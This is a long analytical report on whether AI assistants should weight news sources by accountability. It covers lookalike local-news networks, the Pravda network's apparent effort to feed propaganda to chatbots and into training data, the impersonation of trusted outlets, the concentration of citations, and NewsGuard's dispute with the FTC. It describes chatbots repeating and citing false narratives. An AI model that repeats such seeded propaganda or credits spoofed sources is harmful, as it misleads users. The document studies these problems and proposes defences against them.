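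NPR reported a similar problem with ChatGPT a month later. In *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, Huo (2026) examined ten sites that each promoted one Democrat in a competitive House race. They belonged to a network of 37 that the security firm VisionHeight had identified. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). One site, the Kalamazoo Beacon, described itself in its source code as reporting on southwest Michigan, but all 16 of its stories were about the same candidate. NPR could not find out who ran the sites.

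An assistant that checked who owned the Beacon would have had good reason to distrust it. It could also have noticed that this supposed local newspaper covered nothing else. Huo reports that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, so a search system can keep such pages out of view. But in NewsGuard's audit, which used different questions, Google's Gemini cited lookalike sites in 41.7% of answers.

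### Propaganda aimed at AI systems

Some propaganda may be aimed mainly at AI systems. In February 2024, the French government agency VIGINUM exposed a network of more than 190 pro-Russian websites, now usually called the Pravda network, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026). A year later, the American Sunlight Project warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than people, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

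*A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports a NewsGuard audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated false narratives from a Moscow-based network 33% of the time. The network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, and NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* counts 207 false claims behind them. If every article carried one of those claims, each claim appeared about 17,000 times on average. An assistant that grouped copies together would remove most of the advantage gained from this repetition, even without knowing who owned the sites.

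#### Deliberate feeding or a lack of better pages?

Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's explanation. In April 2025, they gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 prompts based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeating each prompt four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim.

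Nearly all of the 34 answers with Pravda links came from prompts about obscure details that mainstream outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that the chatbots had run into "data voids", topics with few reliable pages, and found little evidence of "grooming", the deliberate feeding of falsehoods to AI systems. They also criticized NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of prompts, for using obscure prompts designed to evade safety filters, and for counting claims as repeated when the chatbots had flagged them as disinformation.

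NewsGuard, which offers prompts to researchers on request, replies that its tests should include leading questions and requests for false articles because some users ask such questions and propagandists use chatbots to write such articles. It also tests claims in the month they spread, while later tests benefit from fact checks published by then. These are fair reasons for the results to differ, but they also mean that the 33% figure does not estimate what an ordinary user would see.

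The experiment can't rule out that the Pravda network is feeding chatbots deliberately. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming should produce Pravda citations across many kinds of prompt. But a propagandist with limited influence would succeed first on topics that nobody else covers, which would produce the same pattern the experiment found. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states may target data voids on purpose. Riddle also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. The experiment provides stronger evidence of where chatbots fail than of what the network's operators intend.

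The cause matters less for accountability weighting than whether an accountable source has covered the claim. If a newspaper has investigated it, weighting can rank its report above the propaganda. If nobody has, weighting can at most make the assistant less confident. Publishing better coverage doesn't always solve the problem. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, asked several models about false claims before and after publishing its fact checks, and received misinformation both times.

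#### Propaganda in training data

A developer can block a propaganda site from retrieval as soon as someone identifies it, but removing its influence from a trained model is much harder. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use for training, held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is still a tiny share of the archive, which collects roughly two billion pages a month.

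A page's presence in the archive doesn't show that a model learned its content. DFRLab could not run a large test of Pravda articles because most were published after the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained. The model did reproduce an article by the Russian state outlet RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. But it reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Developers can filter out such material before training. *TildeOpen LLM* reports excluding domains under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network. This only works against known networks, so it would miss a newly opened site.

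#### NewsGuard's false-claim monitor

NewsGuard also regularly tests how often leading chatbots repeat false claims in the news. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that the rate rose from 18% in August 2024 to 35% in August 2025. The rate rose partly because chatbots stopped declining to answer. By August 2025 they responded to every prompt, according to NewsGuard. The increase is therefore weak evidence that manipulators had become more skilful.

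The rate also changes a lot from month to month. It was 28% in June 2025 and 20% in July (NewsGuard, 2025; NewsGuard's *AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025), then 35% in August. A January 2026 test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims found a rate of just over 28% (NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor*, 2026). With only ten claims, one that fooled every chatbot on every prompt would add ten percentage points to the rate.

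A "fail rate" can include answers in which the chatbot gave no verdict. Such answers made up 12 points of NewsGuard's 40% figure for June 2025. *AI Misinformation Monitor* (Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues, 2025) found fail rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese, and those rates may also include answers with no verdict.

#### Chatbots against search engines

None of those figures shows whether people would do better without a chatbot. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard compared six chatbots with four search engines, using 15 false narratives from Russia, China and Iran (NPR, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, 2026). They asked two questions about each narrative, one neutral ("did this happen?") and one that assumed the claim was true ("why did this happen?"). The chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time.

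To compare chatbots with search engines, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false narrative at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page uncritically repeated it. Chatbots failed less often than search engines. The AI summaries above search results failed more often than the links did, though Google's summaries, unlike Microsoft Bing's, debunked most of the claims. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many supposed failures gave useful context.

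The chatbots cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at roughly the same rate as these outlets appeared in the search results, so their advantage probably came from how they read the pages rather than from avoiding bad ones. This suggests that a model can resist some propaganda without weighting sources heavily. But sources still seemed to matter for at least one chatbot, since state-aligned sites appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones.

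The test was in English, and NewsGuard had already fact-checked all 15 narratives, some of which had been circulating for months. A new falsehood about a small town would be harder to catch. Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who was not part of the test, told NPR that in his own work he finds more inaccurate answers where questionable sources are common and reliable ones are scarce.

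### When the trusted name is the problem

In a study by the company Forum AI, the answers that looked most professional and had the strongest-looking citations were also the most likely to contain buried errors, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Accountability weighting could add to this problem in three situations.

A manipulator could exploit the weighting by impersonating a trusted outlet. One question in the NPR test was about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The story came from a video that imitated the magazine. Meta AI warned that it could find no official confirmation, but only in the sixth paragraph. Giving *Le Point* extra weight would have made this answer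 worse. Chatbots have also confused long-established publications with Russian lookalikes (Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025)), and models have trouble connecting a known organization with its social media handle. An assistant should therefore credit an outlet with a story only after finding the story on the outlet's own site.

A reputable domain may also carry text that its editors didn't write, such as press releases, sponsored articles and readers' posts. A domain-level rating gives this text the same weight as the newsroom's own reporting. DFRLab found that Llama 3.1 could reproduce, almost verbatim, a press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN about its documentary on the Iraq War. This shows that paid text can enter a model, but not that the reputation of the host site made any difference. User-written reference works face a related risk. *SWARM* (2026),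 a dataset of Russian propaganda in search results, cites Lesplingart and Châtelet (2025), who reported that Wikipedia had used the Pravda network as a source. An assistant should treat a press release as the statement of whoever paid for it, wherever it appears.

The hardest case is a false claim by officials that accountable outlets repeat, as many did before the Iraq War. Five newspapers quoting the same police chief count as one source, just as reprints of an agency story do, and the claim is only as reliable as the chief. Accountability does little to correct this, because British and American law generally protects a newspaper that fairly reports official proceedings, even if officials made false statements in them.

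The official may be mistaken rather than dishonest. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that Los Angeles Mayor Karen Bass cited a poll as evidence that her campaign was gaining momentum, then deleted the post after others exposed the poll as bogus. A newspaper that quoted her accurately would still have passed on the false result. The assistant needs to find out who conducted the poll, which it can't infer from the mayor's position or the newspaper's corrections policy.

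### Defences

Outside audits make expensive signals of accountability harder to fake, but an outlet that knows when the auditor is coming can prepare. Random checks of published articles are harder to prepare for. Suppose a dishonest outlet plants a falsehood in 2% of its articles. If someone checks 50 articles at random, the chance of finding at least one falsehood is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

Whether that risk deters the outlet depends on what it would lose. To use invented dollar amounts, an outlet that spent $200,000 earning its standing faces an expected loss of $128,000 if it has a 64% chance of losing that standing. For a lookalike site that cost $500, the expected loss is $320. Random checks therefore work best when trust is slow or expensive to acquire. They will usually miss a single falsehood that an outlet saves for the week before an election, so checkers should examine the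 most consequential claims as well as a random sample.

Delaying trust in new sites would help against those set up for one campaign. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site covering the state's US Senate race, registered its website on May 30, 2026, according to Novaknown. A rule that gave new sites no accountability bonus for six months would have denied it the bonus through the November 3 election. The rule would also have denied the bonus to an honest newspaper that opened the same day. A patient operator could still wait out the delay. An operator could also buy an older site, so a change of owner should restart the delay.

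The best protection against both capture and impersonation is to let strong evidence override a source's standing. A developer could cap the weight of standing at 2.20, the value for a reliability of 0.9. One piece of evidence that is ten times more likely to appear if the source is wrong than if it is right has a weight of 2.30, which is enough to outweigh the source's standing. Without the cap, a source rated at 0.99 would have a weight of 4.60, and outweighing it would take two independent pieces of such evidence.

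The cap works only if the assistant looks for evidence that could contradict a trusted source and checks where that evidence came from. ChatGPT did something similar in the NPR test when the researchers asked how many people had signed a petition for the resignation of Taiwan's president. It replied that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts rather than audited petition data. In the lead case, a laboratory report showing eleven contaminated schools should outweigh the newspaper's standing if the laboratory confirms the report is genuine. A screenshot of the same report on the anonymous website should count for much less, because anyone could have made it.

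## Would it entrench established outlets?

Protections that make trust slow or expensive to acquire would hold back honest newcomers as well as manipulators.

Some accountability mechanisms cost about the same whatever a publisher's size. In an invented example, a libel lawyer on retainer, an outside audit and a part-time standards editor together cost $60,000 a year. A national newspaper that publishes 20,000 articles a year would pay $3 per article, a weekly with 600 articles would pay $100 per article, and a specialist who writes 50 newsletters would pay $1,200 per newsletter. Bigger newsrooms need more editors, so the costs aren't entirely fixed, but the gap in cost per article would still be large.

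Now suppose assistants cite outlets with these mechanisms more often, which raises those outlets' income from AI companies and AI users by 10%. A national newspaper that earns $2 million from these sources gains $200,000, which covers the cost of the mechanisms and leaves $140,000 for more editors. The weekly earns $5,000 from them and would gain only $500, so it doesn't buy the mechanisms. Next year the newspaper is further ahead, even if the weekly's articles were just as accurate.

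Some of this entrenchment would be deserved. If the extra editors cut the newspaper's error rate from 5% to 3%, users get better answers. But if both papers were already at 3% and only one could afford the audit, users gain nothing from the preference and may lose the weekly's reporting. Citation counts look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need evidence on whether accountability mechanisms reduce errors, which is still missing.

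AI citations currently bring outlets little money through visits. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, cites an estimate that people click about one AI citation link in twenty. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) estimates that visits from ordinary search to the outlets it tracks fell from 2.8 billion a month in May 2024 to 1.6 billion in June 2026. The number of bylined authors at those outlets fell from 157,000 in March 2018 to 38,000 in September 2026. That decline began long before AI search, but it means many newsrooms have less money to cover the fixed costs. Carragher expects falling revenue to favour larger organizations for this reason.

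### How concentrated are AI citations already?

AI citations are already concentrated, although few systems are known to weight accountability. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analyzed 24,069 conversations that people had with 12 search models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. Of the 366,087 citations in the answers, 9% went to news outlets. Yang took quality scores from Lin and colleagues' combined expert ratings, and judged an outlet's political leaning by whether mostly Democrats or mostly Republicans shared it on Twitter.

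| Share of news citations | OpenAI | Google | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cited outlet | 22.8% (Reuters) | 4.3% (India Times) | 3.2% (BBC) |
| Top 20 outlets | 67.3% | 31.9% | 28.5% |
| High-quality outlets | 96.2% | 92.2% | 89.7% |
| Left-leaning outlets | 14.5% | 26.3% | 23.6% |
| Right-leaning outlets | 0.3% | 0.8% | 1.2% |

Most of the remaining citations went to outlets near the political centre. OpenAI's citations were concentrated partly because its models relied heavily on news agencies, and the two outlets they cited most were Reuters and the Associated Press. But they also cited only 707 different news outlets, about half of Perplexity's 1,430.

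Users may not push developers to broaden this selection. In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, Yang found no significant link between which answer people preferred and the quality or leaning of the outlets cited.

Carragher compared how concentrated citations and visits were, using the Herfindahl–Hirschman index and October 2026 ownership data for 9,761 news sites. The index, a standard measure of market concentration, is the sum of the squared market shares, so four outlets with 25% each give 4 × 25² = 2,500, while a hundred with 1% each give 100. In the median country, the index for citations was between 1.23 (Grok) and 2.08 (Gemini) times the index for visits. When Carragher grouped outlets by owner, the range was 1.11 to 1.79.

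Popularity explains only part of this. The most cited outlet was also the most visited in just 21 of 76 countries. If the systems agreed with one another only because they all followed popularity, their rankings of outlets would correlate at about 0.26, but they correlated at 0.65. The systems must share some other preference, which could be for reputation, English or pages that are easy to retrieve. Some concentration may also be unavoidable, because an assistant that always cites the best three pages will rarely cite an outlet that usually comes fourth.

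Carragher estimates that US ownership concentration would rise by 33% if all search traffic went through Google's AI summaries and followed their citations. By comparison, the Paramount Skydance takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery in October 2026 raised it by about 10%. The 33% estimate describes a hypothetical extreme, and the citation data come mostly from English questions.

A British test found even higher concentration. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) put 100 news questions to four AI tools in late 2025. On average, each tool gave 34% of its news citations to a single brand (Tobitt, 2026, *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands*). The BBC received 41% of those in Google's AI summaries, while the *Guardian* received 37% in Gemini and 27% in ChatGPT. Nielsen calculated that the tools were far more concentrated than any route by which British people reached online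 news in 2017 (Nielsen, 2026, *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated than other forms of access*). Nielsen warns that the data aren't directly comparable, since the 2017 figures track real users and an AI model wrote IPPR's questions.

The BBC's 41% is close to its existing share of traffic, which Carragher estimates at 40% of visits to British news sites with a known owner. Google's summaries may therefore have reproduced an existing advantage rather than created a new one.

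### Do licensing deals bring citations?

AI companies also pay some publishers for access to their articles, and these deals could entrench large outlets even without accountability weighting. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) examined 129.3 million citations from June 2026. Among news pages that ChatGPT cited at least once, those from publishers with an OpenAI deal averaged 10.2 citations, 48% more than the 6.9 average for those from publishers with no deal. Publishers with Google or Perplexity deals had no similar advantage on those companies' platforms.

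Large publishers are more likely to get both deals and citations, so the 48% probably overstates the effect of the deals. Publishers that had signed only with OpenAI offer a better comparison. They earned 112% more citations per page than unlicensed publishers on ChatGPT, but also 45% more on other platforms, where the deal shouldn't matter. Dividing 2.12 by 1.45 leaves an advantage of about 46% specific to ChatGPT, which could still reflect a preference that predates the deals. BuzzStream's *Do AI Data Partnerships with News Platforms Influence Citations?* notes that seven of the ten most cited news sites in its data were OpenAI partners, but warns against treating the correlation as causal. BuzzStream, OtterlyAI and PressRanger all sell services to marketers.

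Licensing deals with AI companies may affect visits more than citations. *Publishers with AI licensing deals have seven times the clickthrough rate* (Buttle, 2025) reports figures from the company Tollbit and says that ChatGPT shows some partners' articles in large feature boxes. OpenAI had about 40 deals by then, mostly with big English-language publishers. An interviewee told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. Buttle asks how a new outlet can grow big enough to get a deal without already having one.

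A publisher needs bargaining power to get a deal with an AI developer, but it doesn't need a good record on corrections. Accountability weighting would at least give a small outlet a standard it could try to meet. If a developer used both deals and accountability weighting, the same large publishers could benefit from each.

### What happened when platforms changed their rankings?

Facebook tried something similar in 2018. In January, Mosseri (2018), then head of its News Feed, announced that the company had surveyed US users about which news sources they knew and trusted, and would rank posts partly by the results. By May, according to Nieman Lab, Facebook was ranking trusted outlets higher and others lower.

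Facebook ignored ratings from people who didn't recognize an outlet. Research by Rand and Pennycook suggested that this would make the ratings much less useful, although it seems fair to small publishers (Nieman Lab, 2018). People who know a fake-news site often like it, so unfamiliarity is a helpful warning sign. Rand acknowledged to MIT Sloan that counting unfamiliarity could hurt good outlets that are new or serve a niche audience. He suggested showing people a sample of an unfamiliar outlet's work before asking them to rate it. An assistant could similarly read a sample of articles from an unrated site.

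Nobody appears to have isolated the trust survey's effect on small outlets. A week before announcing the survey, Facebook had said it would show more posts from friends and family, and at the end of January it said it would promote local news. CJR's *Facebook struggles to promote ‘meaningful interactions’ for local publishers, data shows* (2018) tracked 13 regional news outlets for the next nine weeks. Eleven averaged fewer reactions, shares and comments per post than in the previous two years, and the overall average fell from 211 to 153. At many of them the decline had begun in late 2016 or early 2017, so the new ranking wasn't the only cause. These were also big-city outlets, such as the *Denver Post* and the *Boston Globe*, rather than small local ones. In August, NewsWhip's *Local publishers are thriving on social* (2018) gave a much more positive account, though NewsWhip sells social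 media analytics.

A later change had a much larger effect. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 national US news organizations fell by about 78% in that period, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Low-quality outlets lost the most, but high-quality ones also lost heavily, so good standards protected them only partly. The sample included no local outlets.

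Google's YouTube has favoured established news organizations more openly. During the 2020 US election, YouTube said that, on election topics, it recommended the top ten "authoritative" news channels over 14 times more than the top ten other channels. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) had already studied recommendations among nearly 800 political channels in *Algorithmic Extremism*. MobileSyrup (2019) reports that they concluded the algorithm seemed to favour mainstream media over independent creators and did not direct people to radical videos. A policy that reduces exposure to extremists can therefore also reduce the audience of harmless independent creators.

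Many small websites reported losing 70 to 100% of their traffic after Google changed its search ranking in September 2023 (PPC Land). The product review site HouseFresh lost 95% of its Google traffic and took two years to recover, which its managing editor credited to "hard work and a lot of luck" (PPC Land). Sites that lost traffic are more likely to speak up, so these reports don't show the average effect. Google's stated aim was to show helpful content, not to reward accountability. But HouseFresh's experience shows how long a ranking error can last for a publisher with no easy way to contest it.

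### Who would lose?

A freelancer's standing would depend on where she published. An investigation she published in a newspaper would have the backing of its editors and lawyers. The same investigation in her own newsletter would not, even if the evidence were identical. A pseudonymous engineer who writes about bridge failures would have a similar problem, and a new outlet would have neither accountability mechanisms nor a track record.

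Specialist publications do better than these examples might suggest. In a separate test covering 16 US industries, OtterlyAI and PressRanger found that niche and trade outlets received 75.8% of news citations, with the rest going to general news outlets. Most of the specialist outlets had no licensing deal. The questions were about companies and products, so the figures may not apply to politics. Many trade publications also have the institutional backing of an editor and a publisher.

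Local outlets can miss out on income even when their reporting reaches the user. If a national newspaper rewrites a local paper's story about lead in the schools, an assistant that favours the better-funded outlet will cite the rewrite instead of the original.

Outlets that don't publish in English are already at a disadvantage. In Carragher's data, English-language outlets made up 27% of the sites and received 40% of the visits but 62% of the citations, partly because the questions were mostly in English. When Suzgun and colleagues asked questions in Hindi, assistants cited fewer pages and answered less accurately. In ordinary search, *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024) found the BBC among the top news sources in Brazil, the United Kingdom and the United States, while the Brazilian magazine *Veja* was not among the top sources in Brazil. Weighting that relied on English-language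 rating bodies would probably widen these gaps.

The most serious problem arises where a government has weakened the institutions that hold publishers to account. Under the European Media Freedom Act, news organizations can qualify for certain protections by declaring to large platforms that they follow editorial standards overseen by a regulator or a body such as a press council. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe's *Submission to the Targeted Consultation on Article 18(9) EMFA* (2025) argues that in many southern and eastern EU countries such bodies are "non-existent, dysfunctional, or lack independence". Making membership a condition would penalize independent outlets for their governments' failures. The submission concerns online platforms rather than AI assistants, but an assistant that rewarded press council membership would penalize these outlets in the same way.

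Weighting sources this way could also help state-controlled outlets, which usually have editors, lawyers and good relations with the regulator. Carragher found that when people asked AI systems questions in their country's own language, state-controlled outlets received 1.65 times as many citations as commercial outlets with similar traffic. The state-controlled outlets' share of citations roughly matched their share of visits, while the commercial outlets' share of citations was 0.61 times their share of visits. Russia and China account for most of the effect. An assistant that treated the state-controlled outlets' formal arrangements as proof of accountability would widen the gap.

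### When established outlets are wrong together

Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most leading American news organizations reported official claims about weapons of mass destruction with little challenge. Reporters in the Washington bureau of Knight Ridder, which owned about 30 regional newspapers, quoted intelligence officials who doubted the evidence. Inspectors later found no stockpiles. Knight Ridder's papers had editors and corrections pages too, so an AI system that weighted sources by accountability alone would have treated them much like the *New York Times*, while one that weighted sources by fame would have ranked them far lower.

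The outsiders in the second case had much less institutional backing. In February 2020, the *Washington Post* called the theory that the coronavirus had escaped from a Chinese laboratory already "debunked", and many other outlets dismissed it too. Amateur investigators, some of them anonymous, worked out that a close relative of the virus had come from a mine where workers fell seriously ill in 2012. The Wuhan laboratory that held the samples later confirmed this. The *Post*'s correction policy did work, but only in 2021, more than a year after the article, when the paper removed the word "debunked" and published a correction. This doesn't show where the virus came from, but the outsiders were right that the question was still open.

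In both cases, many outlets relied on a few officials or scientists. Suppose ten newspapers with a reliability of 0.9 repeat one official's claim. If an assistant counts them as independent, their combined weight is 22. To change its answer, it would need ten pieces of contrary evidence, each ten times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. If it counts them as one source, one such piece is enough. Much of the danger therefore comes from miscounting sources, and accountability weighting increases the effect of a miscount by giving each newspaper more weight.

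Nobody appears to have counted how often outsiders are right when they contradict the established press. *True, justified, belief?* argues that mainstream outlets notice and correct one another's errors because they compete, while fringe outlets escape that scrutiny. The higher rate of misinformation in posts linking to low-rated sites also suggests that the established press is right more often in these disputes, but those posts weren't a sample of such disputes. Famous cases are a poor guide because people mostly remember the outsiders who were right.

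Even if outsiders are rarely right, an assistant might do better by examining their evidence. Suppose accountable outlets are right in 95 of 100 disputes with outsiders. An assistant that always believes the outlets makes five errors. One that examines the evidence might correctly side with the outsiders in three of those five cases but be fooled in two of the other 95, for a total of four errors. If it were fooled four times, it would make six errors and be less accurate than if it had always believed the outlets. Some errors also matter more than others, so a developer might accept a few more errors about things like film releases to catch one about a war.

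### Lowering the cost for small outlets

Liberties proposes judging editorial oversight by "functional rather than formal criteria". For an assistant, this would mean checking what happens when someone reports an error, rather than whether the publisher employs a lawyer or belongs to a council. A rating body could send the engineer a genuine mistake from his newsletter and see whether he corrects it visibly. He could pass this test at almost no expense, but so could the operator of a lookalike site, who might correct small errors and leave the important falsehoods alone. The test therefore needs to include some important claims, which people would have to choose and check.

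Liberties also wants platforms to publish their criteria and their reasons for accepting or rejecting declarations, and to let anyone report a false one. The same openness would help a small outlet find out why an assistant had discounted it. Independent site owners could do little more than guess why Google's 2023 change had affected them.

Subsidies could lower the cost of formal certification. The European Union has co-funded grants for outlets that want an audit from the Journalism Trust Initiative, and 20 outlets recently completed a fast-track program in the Western Balkans and Turkey. Certified outlets include large broadcasters such as TF1 in France, but also Afrikelles, which covers women's rights in Africa, and Ecuador Chequea, a fact-checking organization. Specialist outlets outside the richest countries can therefore pass, though it is unclear whether most could afford an audit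 without help. At one count, a third of the outlets registered with the initiative were in Africa, but few registered outlets anywhere had completed an audit.

Accountability weighting could reduce entrenchment if it replaced models' existing tendency to favor popular sources. A weekly with a careful editor and 5,000 readers would then compete on equal terms with a careful national newspaper. If developers added accountability weighting to the existing tendency instead, the national newspaper would keep its advantage.

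Small outlets can also offer evidence that an assistant can check for itself. A specialist who posts her data and calculations gives the assistant something to assess besides her reputation, and she can post them almost as easily as a national newspaper could. A reporter who relies on a confidential source can't offer such evidence. The best assurance available for her story may be that an editor knows the source's name and has seen the documents, and a reporter who publishes alone has no editor.

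## What happened when companies rated news outlets?

A publisher can lose money over a low rating, so it has a reason to fight the rater as well as to improve. NewsGuard's ratings have led to a defamation suit, congressional inquiries and a dispute with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency. These fights were mostly about advertising, but an AI developer that relied on a single rating body could face similar ones.

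Advertisers want ratings because they rarely choose websites one by one. Software buys the space for them, and an average campaign runs on 44,000 sites, according to NewsGuard's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). In 2019, the insurer GEICO was unintentionally the largest advertiser on Sputnik News, a Kremlin-controlled site. NewsGuard offers advertisers an "inclusion list" of acceptable sites to prevent such accidents. A site that isn't on the list may lose income even if no advertiser has looked at it.

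### Complaints from both sides

Newsmax, a conservative cable network and website, began accusing NewsGuard of political bias in 2022. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) says that Newsmax scores well below Fox News, the *Washington Examiner* and *National Review*, and that those three are on the default inclusion list while Newsmax is not. NewsGuard thinks Newsmax is making the accusations because it competes with other conservative outlets for advertisers. A commercial motive would not make the complaint wrong. Republican-led committees in the House of Representatives opened inquiries in 2023.

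Consortium News, a left-leaning website with a low score, sued NewsGuard for defamation that same year. It also sued the US government, arguing that a Defense Department contract had made NewsGuard an arm of the state. A federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025 and barred Consortium News from refiling the same claims. According to NewsGuard, the court held that the ratings were protected editorial opinion and likened them to a newspaper's editorial section.

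The court did not have to decide whether the rating was right. American law generally protects an opinion if the speaker discloses the facts behind it, and NewsGuard publishes its reasons with each score. Defamation law therefore puts less pressure on a rating body than on a newspaper that accuses someone of a crime. An outlet with a harsh rating has to rely mostly on NewsGuard's own complaints process or on politicians.

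The Global Disinformation Index, a British nonprofit that also rated sites for advertisers, lost support sooner. In December 2022 it named the ten American news sites it considered most likely to spread disinformation, all of them conservative or libertarian. To explain why it included *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, the index cited a lack of published policies on matters such as authorship, fact-checking and corrections. A publisher could thus lose advertising over a missing policy page even if nobody had found a false article. After the *Washington Examiner* reported on the list in February 2023, Microsoft's advertising company Xandr stopped using the index's ratings, and the National Endowment for Democracy, which Congress funds, ended its support.

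### The FTC demands NewsGuard's records

In November 2024, Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, wrote on X that the two raters had "led collusive ad-boycotts" to censor conservative and independent media. Two days later, Brendan Carr, a member of the Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of belonging to a "censorship cartel" in a letter to the heads of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Apple. President Trump made both men chairmen of their agencies in January 2025.

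On May 20, 2025, the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. Its 31 requests covered documents back to the company's founding in 2018, including financial reports, reporters' notes and the names of customers. NewsGuard handed over 41,183 pages. According to NewsGuard, its legal costs by January 2026 exceeded 28% of its revenue from the advertising services under investigation. The Global Disinformation Index received a similar demand with 29 requests and also asked the FTC to cancel it.

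The FTC was also reviewing a merger between Omnicom and the Interpublic Group, which together would become the world's largest buyer of advertising space. In June 2025 it proposed to approve the deal if the new company agreed not to steer advertising according to publishers' political or ideological viewpoints. The FTC said individual advertisers could still choose where their ads appeared.

Newsmax objected that this condition would still let Omnicom use NewsGuard, which says it rates journalistic practice rather than politics. The final version, in September, expanded the definition of viewpoints to include judgements about "the veracity of news reporting" and "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics". It covers much of what NewsGuard measures, and would probably also cover a rating based only on whether a site corrects its errors, so a rater couldn't avoid the condition by measuring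 accountability instead of content.

NewsGuard says that only Newsmax and groups it funds asked for the change. But Ferguson's *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* also cites a comment from GB News, a British broadcaster. After the final version came out, a long-time client told NewsGuard it would not renew its contract because recent developments called for "a more cautious approach".

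### The lawsuit and the settlements

In January 2026, NewsGuard asked the FTC to cancel the demand, and on February 6 it sued. FIRE (2026), the free speech organization representing NewsGuard, claims that the FTC retaliated against NewsGuard for its perceived viewpoints, that the demand was unjustified and too burdensome, and that the merger condition targeted protected speech. In March, the FTC refused to cancel the demand.

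On April 15, the FTC and eight states sued three more advertising companies, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, and settled with them the same day. The next day, the FTC withdrew its demand for NewsGuard's records, saying the settlement meant it no longer needed them. NewsGuard replied that the settlement had made matters worse by extending the Omnicom condition to all three companies. Havas later accepted a similar order, the last of the industry's "Big Six" agencies to do so, counting Omnicom and IPG separately (FTC).

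The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026) bars WPP's American media-buying business for ten years from relying on lists or ratings of publishers' viewpoints or journalistic standards to decide where clients' ads go. WPP may use such a list if a client expressly asks for it, but may not offer one client's list to another. An advertiser can therefore still choose to use NewsGuard's ratings, but WPP can't make them the default. The order doesn't protect fraudulent content. WPP did not admit any wrongdoing.

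Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have restrained the FTC while the case continued. A lawyer for NewsGuard told the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker that the judge had found no irreparable harm (*FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*). The refusal didn't settle whether the FTC had retaliated. NewsGuard immediately appealed, and it may ask for an injunction again.

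The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the appeal on October 6, 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges questioned NewsGuard's lawyer about what harm the FTC's investigation and merger settlement had caused. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December, so the lawsuit is still open and the agencies remain bound by their orders.

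### Protected opinion or organized boycott?

NewsGuard argues that a rating is an opinion about journalism, that the First Amendment protects even a biased opinion, and that the government may not punish a company to correct the balance of private speech. Its case therefore doesn't depend on its ratings being fair. Anyone who thinks they are unfair can criticize them, publish their own or refuse to buy them. NewsGuard also told the FTC that it had less than 0.1% of the market for tools that help advertisers avoid unsuitable sites, which would make it an unlikely organizer of a boycott.

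The FTC's case is about how competing ad agencies use ratings. It alleges that from 2018 the agencies worked through trade associations to set a common "Brand Safety Floor" that targeted misinformation. A website that one agency avoids can still sell ad space through the others, but if all the large agencies agree on the same standard, the site has almost no other way to sell it. Advertisers also can't switch to an agency with a different policy.

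When agencies all follow one list, a site wrongly excluded from it is more likely to be shut out everywhere, even if the list is no less accurate than the agencies' separate judgements. Suppose each of six agencies has a 30% chance of wrongly excluding a certain site. If they decide independently, the chance that all six exclude it is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%. If they all follow one list with the same 30% chance of error, it is 30%.

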